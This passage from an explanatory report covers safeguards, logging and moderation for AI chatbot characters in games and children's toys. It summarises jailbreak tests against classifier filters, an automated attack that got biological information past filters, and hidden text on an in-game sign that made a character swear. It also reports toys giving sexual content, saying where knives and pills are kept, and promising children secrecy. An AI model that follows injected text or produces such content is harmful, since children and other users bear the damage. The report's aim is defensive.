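| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest improvement is the drop in extra computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model it protects. Anthropic also reports an 87% fall in refusals, but that compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. Compared with the earlier system in the table, refusals fell by about a third.

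The improvement in security is less certain. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. However, if it had been exactly as weak as the earlier system, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding at most one. Experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

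Automated attacks have since become a bigger concern. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reported an automated attack that got harmful biological information past Anthropic's classifiers and past the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5. Developing the attack cost $330 for Anthropic's classifiers and $210 for GPT-5's filter, and took at least 660,000 queries in each case. If a game limited each account to two requests a minute, one account would need more than seven months to send that many. But the limit wouldn't stop someone from developing an attack through another service that uses the same filter, then trying it in the game.

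Some newer models have done well against simpler attacks. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tried 1,500 combinations of common methods on each of several models, using questions about weapons and cyberattacks (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They didn't test attacks that adapt to the model's responses, such as the automated one from February, so their results don't show that the best models can resist those. All four models now have successors or newer competitors, but the size of the gap still matters to deployers because the level of protection can vary greatly between providers.

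### From chemical weapons to swear words

The method behind these classifiers should work for other subjects, and Anthropic says it can be adapted to any topic. A deployer or provider could write rules about profanity, generate examples and train a filter on them. The test results are harder to apply elsewhere, because the tests defined success in a way that suits weapons. A filter that lets out a few fragments still prevents most of the harm when someone needs many accurate steps to make a nerve agent, but not when a player wants Darth Vader to say a slur, which takes only one word.

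For a time, a fault in Anthropic's first contest let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged a reply. That is roughly 95 words, which is too short for full instructions for a weapon but long enough for a character to say almost anything that would embarrass a games company.

Profanity filters are also likely to raise more false alarms than weapons filters. Ordinary users rarely ask how to purify restricted chemicals, but they swear, quote songs and have surnames that resemble rude words. Whether a word is offensive also depends on the age of the audience, the dialect and who is speaking. A refusal rate of 0.05% for weapons is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a profanity filter in a game with many teenage players.

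Grooming is even further from what Anthropic tested. It may involve no forbidden information, and the harm may become clear only after many conversations. A filter for grooming would need long, reliably labeled examples, which are hard to collect because the real ones involve children.

Timm and colleagues add that developers have put most of their effort into protecting against biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a model that is weak there is probably weak on other subjects too. But a model that resists every known attack about nerve agents may still tell a ten-year-old a dirty joke, and the maker of the game would have to test for that separately.

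## Logs, user reports and moderation

When a filter misses a bad reply, it doesn't alert the deployer. Noticing the failure and finding its cause both depend on what the deployer has recorded. But people tell toys, games and chatbots private things, so a leak of those records can harm users.

### What testers heard from a teddy bear

In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund published tests of toys with built-in chatbots. One of the toys was Kumma, FoloToy's $99 teddy bear, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner picked another model on a web page.

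*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross et al., 2025) found that early in a conversation, Kumma tended to give a little information about topics such as drugs, then change the subject. Its safeguards failed in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. Once the testers had raised one sexual topic, Kumma went into graphic detail and introduced others, including teacher-student role play. It also told them where people keep knives, pills and matches.

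The testers were adults who sometimes kept pressing these subjects, and they acknowledged that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. Their results show what the bear could say, but only FoloToy's own logs could have shown how often children heard it.

Kumma also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, but it was running a model from the French company Mistral at the time. Later press accounts mixed up the models. *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* (Landymore) attributes the advice about knives and pills to Mistral. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) quotes the match instructions but describes the bear as using GPT-4o mini. The original testers had recorded which model was running, but an engineer who relied on the later accounts might have replaced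 the wrong one.

### What a useful record contains

| Field | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| The exact context, with the role and origin of each part | Whether the bad reply followed from the user's words, another player's name, an old message or the deployer's own instructions |
| Retrieved content, with its version | Whether a wrong refund policy came from an outdated page or from the model |
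| Model version and settings | Whether the failures began when somebody changed the model |
| The model's original reply and the one the user received | Whether a filter or another program altered the words on the way |
| Each filter's score and decision | Whether a filter misjudged the reply, ran out of time or never ran |
| Tool calls and the results of checks in code | Whether the reply changed anything outside the conversation |
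| Time, session and a pseudonymous user | Whether one person tried 400 phrases or 400 people tried the same one |

The visible conversation isn't enough to explain a model's response, because it is only part of the context the model received. A website owner whose plugin dashboard omitted forged messages would have blamed the model for following an instruction the dashboard didn't show.

A full copy of the context also lets a developer reproduce the failure. If a toy bear starts talking about sex 35 minutes into a conversation, the developer can send the saved context to the model a hundred times and count the bad replies, without holding a hundred long conversations.

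Logs from voice products can mislead because the model may receive something other than what the user said. Miko 3, a robot that Murray and colleagues also tested, sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. When a tester said "Hey Miko, dance", the robot described a move that players make in the game. If a child had said this, someone reading only the robot's reply would think the robot had raised the game unprompted, while someone reading the transcript would think the child had. Only a recording would show what the child said, but a child's voice is probably the most sensitive data a toy company can hold. Deleting the audio after a few days and keeping the transcript longer is a reasonable compromise.

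The pseudonym can be a code that the server calculates from the account number and a secret key. Investigators can then connect one person's attempts without seeing a name, and a few authorized staff can use the key to identify the person in an emergency, such as a threat of suicide. Without a secret key, anyone who knew the method could calculate the code for every account number and match the codes to those in the logs. The pseudonym does not hide the text itself, in which a child may mention her name, her school and her brother.

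### What reports leave out

A deployer that keeps only reported conversations, as Epic does in Fortnite, can't tell how often its characters fail. If a product has *n* conversations, a share *p* of them go wrong and people report a share *q* of the failures, the deployer should expect *npq* reports. It knows *n* and the number of reports, but it can't calculate *p* without knowing *q*. Twenty reports from a million conversations could mean 20 failures that people always report, or 2,000 that they report 1% of the time.

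The people most likely to cause failures are the least likely to report them. Suppose a game has 100 failures in a week. Ten happen to players who weren't trying to cause them, and who report 30% of them. The other 90 happen to players who were trying, and who report 1%. The deployer receives about four reports. The next week, a phrase that triggers failures spreads among players, and the deliberate failures rise from 90 to 900. Total failures have risen about ninefold, but reports have only tripled, to about 12.

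A child alone with a toy has no bystanders to report a bad reply, as a squad would, and usually no report button. A three-year-old also won't know that a reply was wrong. Researchers have found toys that promise to keep secrets, according to *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Such a promise might discourage a child from telling a parent.

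User reports catch things that automatic checks miss. A filter blocks only what it detects, so a log of blocked replies contains none of the bad replies that got through. A player who hears an obscene pun can report it even if it looks innocent in writing.

A deployer that stores no conversation text can still count, for each character, how many conversations take place, how many end suddenly and how often the filter blocks something. A jump in blocks would suggest that an attack had begun, though the count wouldn't show what phrase the attackers were using.

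### How much to keep, and for how long

| What the deployer keeps | Detection | Privacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, indefinitely | Measures failure rates and can trace old incidents | A leak exposes every conversation | Protecting a growing archive |
| Everything, for 30 days | The same for recent incidents, nothing for older ones | A leak exposes a month of conversations | Slightly less storage, but deletion must work everywhere, including backups |
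| A random 1% of conversations | Estimates common failures, usually misses rare ones | A leak exposes few users, though in full | Little storage and a manageable amount to review |
| Reported conversations only | Finds what somebody objected to, with no failure rate | A leak exposes the least, but often the most upsetting | Little storage, but somebody must read each report |

Storage is rarely the main expense. Mian and colleagues estimated 50 million requests a day. If each comes with 2,000 tokens of context, or about 8 kilobytes, a day's log takes up 400 gigabytes, and keeping 30 days of logs costs roughly $300 a month at typical cloud prices. Having people read the logs costs far more. If a reviewer needs one minute for each conversation, reviewing 1% of a million conversations takes 167 hours, so most deployers will need software to choose which ones people read.

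Sampling works well for common failures. If a phrase causes 500 failures in a day, a 1% sample has a 99% chance of including at least one. If it causes only ten, the chance is about 10%. The sample should contain whole conversations, because a pattern such as grooming is rarely visible in single messages.

Deleting logs after a set time reduces how much a thief can take. A service with 10,000 conversations a day holds 300,000 under a 30-day limit, compared with 7.3 million after two years without one. But the limit has to suit how long the product remembers conversations. When PIRG tested toys again in 2026, the GoLabs AI Panda could resume a conversation a month later, according to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. Once its safeguards had failed, turning it off and on didn't restore them, so what an older sibling had said could carry over into a younger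 child's conversation. With a 30-day limit, the exchange that caused the failure might have been deleted from the log while the toy was still using it. Shortening the toy's memory would be better than keeping the log longer.

Most products probably need to keep all logs for a few weeks, a small random sample for longer, and reported conversations until somebody has dealt with them. The case for keeping less is stronger for young children's toys, although these get the fewest useful reports.

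### Two leaks in early 2026

Bondu sells a plush toy that talks to children using models from OpenAI and Google. In *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, security researcher Joseph Thacker (2026) describes how a friend helping him investigate the toy found the address of the company's administration panel in about 30 minutes. Anyone with a Google account could log in to the panel.

The panel contained the transcripts of children's conversations with the toy, about 50,000 chats according to Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026). It also showed the children's names and birth dates, the names of relatives, and the goals parents had set. A visitor could also update the toys' software. A second flaw let anyone retrieve a child's profile by guessing an ID.

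Bondu automatically deleted audio recordings after a set period, but transcripts accumulated. The toy's software put earlier conversations into the model's context, so the company had a use for some transcripts, but it could have kept a short summary and deleted the full text.

The researchers emailed Bondu's support team at 4:43 on a Saturday afternoon, then contacted the chief executive on LinkedIn. Bondu took the panel offline at 6:54, ten minutes after he received the details. It then checked the panel's access logs and found no unauthorized visitors except the two researchers. A deployer therefore needs to log who reads the conversations, as well as the conversations themselves. At Bondu, the readers included every employee, because the whole team shared the customer support work.

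A far larger leak involved Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes people's questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, an independent researcher accessed 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Some users had asked how to kill themselves painlessly. The developer had misconfigured Firebase, a Google service that stores data for apps, so anyone could register as an "authenticated" user and read the database.

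The OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) gives different figures for the same app, 406 million records from more than 18 million users, and attributes them to the security group CovertLabs. The counts may measure different things, since a record is not necessarily a message. CovertLabs also found leaks in 196 of 198 iPhone apps, most of them AI apps, though the share may be so high partly because of how the group chose the apps.

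Both companies' systems checked that a visitor had signed in, but not that the visitor had permission to see the data. Stricter prompts and filters would not have prevented this. Chat & Ask AI's database held complete chat histories, the time of each chat, the settings and the exact model, which is close to what an investigator would want. A deployer that keeps such a record should store it separately from the app's database, with no direct route from the internet, and give access to as few people as possible.

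### What the model provider can see

A provider usually keeps its own copy of the text for a time to look for abuse. In 2025, OpenAI's standard practice was to keep text sent through its API for up to 30 days, and Google's was to keep Gemini API text for 55 days. Anthropic normally deleted such text within 30 days but could keep conversations for up to two years if its systems had flagged them. These periods may have changed since, and some large customers negotiate their own. A deployer that promises users it will delete everything immediately therefore has to check what its provider keeps.

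OpenAI and Anthropic also let the deployer attach a pseudonymous identifier for each end user. If one player sends thousands of requests about weapons, the provider can then flag that player's identifier instead of suspending the whole product.

Even with identifiers, the provider may not know that its model is running in a teddy bear. A sexual conversation that would be acceptable in a product for adults looks much the same when it comes from a toy. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that it monitors its services for violations and gives companies tools to detect harmful content. But according to Harding, it didn't suspend FoloToy until a day after their report came out. Either OpenAI's monitoring had missed the problem or the company hadn't acted on it.

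In March 2026 PIRG said that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions about its plans when it signed up as a developer, according to Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. Only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot imitating a teddy bear on each of three platforms, in less than 15 minutes each time. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the platforms as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so Anthropic's question did not prevent PIRG from building the chatbot on its platform.

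Rules on minors vary between providers, and between a provider's own chatbot and other companies' products that use its models. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their chatbots, and Anthropic bars everyone under 18. But OpenAI lets toymakers use its models and makes the toymakers responsible for keeping minors safe. Google told PIRG that developers may not use its AI in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini. Google's practice also seems inconsistent with a blanket ban, since it has published a customer story about Miko, which makes robots for children, and Fortnite's Vader ran on Gemini.

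### FoloToy after the suspension

FoloToy stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit, which took a week. When its Kumma bear returned to sale in late November 2025, Landymore found OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 models listed on the page where owners choose a model. He wrote in his headline that OpenAI had restored access, but neither company had confirmed it. That same month, AFP found that FoloToy described the bear on its website as running on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

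In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy still advertised GPT-5.1. The advertising may have been false, or FoloToy may have opened another account under a different name or bought access through an intermediary.

OpenAI had a similar difficulty with another toymaker, Alilo, which advertised its Smart AI Bunny as using GPT-4o mini. OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no activity from the company's web domain. Although a provider can easily close an account, it can't always tell which products use its models.

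The suspension may still have helped. PIRG retested Kumma in December 2025 and found that it no longer explained kinks or how to light matches. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* (2026) reports that PIRG's 2026 tests again found improvements. But CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping* reports that all seven toys in those tests gave some information about where to find dangerous objects. Kumma was apparently one of them. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from the new model, better filters or fear of more bad publicity.

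Suspending a deployer's access to a model can also hurt its users. When the maker of Moxie, an $800 robot, went out of business, parents had to tell their children that the robot would no longer talk to them. A provider that suspends a toy company could distress children in the same way if the company has no other model ready.

### From a complaint to a repair

Moderation works as a loop. The deployer detects a failure, somebody reviews it, developers patch the product and test it again, and the deployer decides whether to sanction anyone. Each round should improve detection, because developers can turn a failure found by accident into an automatic test.

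Complaints need review before any penalty because they can be wrong or dishonest. A deployer with full logs can search them for the conversation shown in a viral screenshot. Without them, it can only deny that the conversation took place, as Chipotle did.

The first patch should stop the damage, for example by blocking a phrase or switching off a tool. A lasting repair, such as removing a secret from the context or adding a check in code, may take longer. Bondu repaired the two flaws that the researchers reported, searched for similar ones, and found several more. It also began setting up a program to reward people who report problems.

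One clean reply doesn't show that a repair worked. Suppose the saved context produced the bad reply 20% of the time before the patch. If the patch did nothing, ten replays would still all come out clean 11% of the time. It takes 14 replays to bring that chance below 5%. Testers should also try other wordings, check that innocent questions still work and hold some long conversations. In PIRG's 2026 tests, the Alilo bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the Panda's after 30 to 40, so both would have passed a five-minute test. Developers should rewrite the saved conversation to remove personal details, then add it to a permanent set of tests that they run whenever the model changes.

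When a character misbehaves, the person talking to it may be the victim, so moderators need to know who wrote each part of the context before they decide on a sanction.

| What the log shows | Who should face a sanction |
|---|---|
| A player tried 40 phrasings until a character said a slur to the squad | The player, perhaps by losing access to AI characters but not to the game |
| A player asked about a sign, and hidden text on it made the character swear | The person who wrote the sign |
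| A child asked an ordinary question and got a sexual answer | No user; the deployer has to repair the product |
| An older brother's conversation stayed in a toy's memory and affected his sister's | No user; the deployer should clear the memory and stop sharing it between children |
| A creator wrote a persona designed to get around the rules | The creator |

An automatic penalty for whoever was speaking would punish the wrong person in the second, third and fourth cases. It would also punish a player for mentioning suicide, when that player needs help. Even a complete log may not show who was using a shared account, which is a reason to start with short suspensions and allow appeals.

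### What Steam expects

In January 2024 Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, announced rules for games that generate content with AI during play. Developers must tell Valve what safeguards will stop the game from producing illegal content, and players can report such content through Steam's in-game menu. Valve doesn't accept adults-only sexual content that AI generates during play. Because the reporting route covers illegal content, it is of little use when a character swears or reveals the murderer in a mystery game, so developers still need their own way for players to report such problems.

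The law firm Fenwick advises in *AI NPCs, Player Prompts & Platform Liability* (2026) that studios may get through store approval more smoothly if they can explain their rate limits, blocked topics, logging and human oversight. It also warns that "the model said it" is generally no defense, because the studio is responsible for what appears in its game.

### Children's privacy and California's chatbot law

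The main US federal law on children's data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), covers services aimed at children under 13 and other services that know they are collecting a child's personal information. These services generally need a parent's verifiable consent before they collect such information, which includes recordings of a child's voice. Under a revised rule that companies had to follow by April 2026, they must have a written retention policy and may keep the data only as long as they reasonably need it for the purpose they collected it for, and never indefinitely. A toymaker can therefore justify keeping transcripts for a limited time to investigate safety problems, but not keeping them just in case they prove useful. OpenAI told Harding that developers who aim products at children must comply with COPPA when it applies.

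California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes ordinary customer service bots, but it excludes game characters only if they can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation unrelated to the game (Mondaq, *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect*, 2026).

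That makes exposure a legal question as well as a technical one. A developer that relies on the system prompt alone doesn't know whether its character qualifies for the exclusion, because courts would have to decide how literally to read "can't". A shopkeeper who forgets every player after each round probably isn't a companion in the first place, but a heroine who remembers the player for months might be.

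On 10 September 2026 California replaced the law's rules on minors with stricter ones, named Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide following conversations with ChatGPT. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, operators that allow children must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and must have a protocol for users at risk of suicide or self-harm. Replacing the model behind a character might well count as a substantial modification. The law also requires independent safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*, and auditors will have little to examine if the operator has kept no records.

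Operators must also notify parents in certain cases if a child has threatened self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). They can't do that if their logs are too anonymous to trace to an account.

By default, the law requires a chatbot's lasting memory to be off for children, with some exceptions from age 16, and limits them to one hour of continuous use. The memory rule addresses the problem with the Panda. The time limit helps less, because both failing toys' safeguards began to weaken well within an hour.

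California has gone further with toys, imposing a four-year ban on the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots for children under 16. According to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand*, New York's governor signed a five-year ban on the sale of toys with AI chatbots in December 2026. It takes effect 90 days after signing. Neither ban exempts companies that monitor their toys well.

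By early December, Amazon had removed most chatbot toys for children from its American store, and brands now need its approval to sell them there. The removals included Miko's robots, although PIRG had just found that Miko had made significant improvements and now lets parents switch the chatbot off. Kumma's maker wasn't on the published list of eight brands, and it also sells the bear on its own website, where Amazon's rules don't apply.
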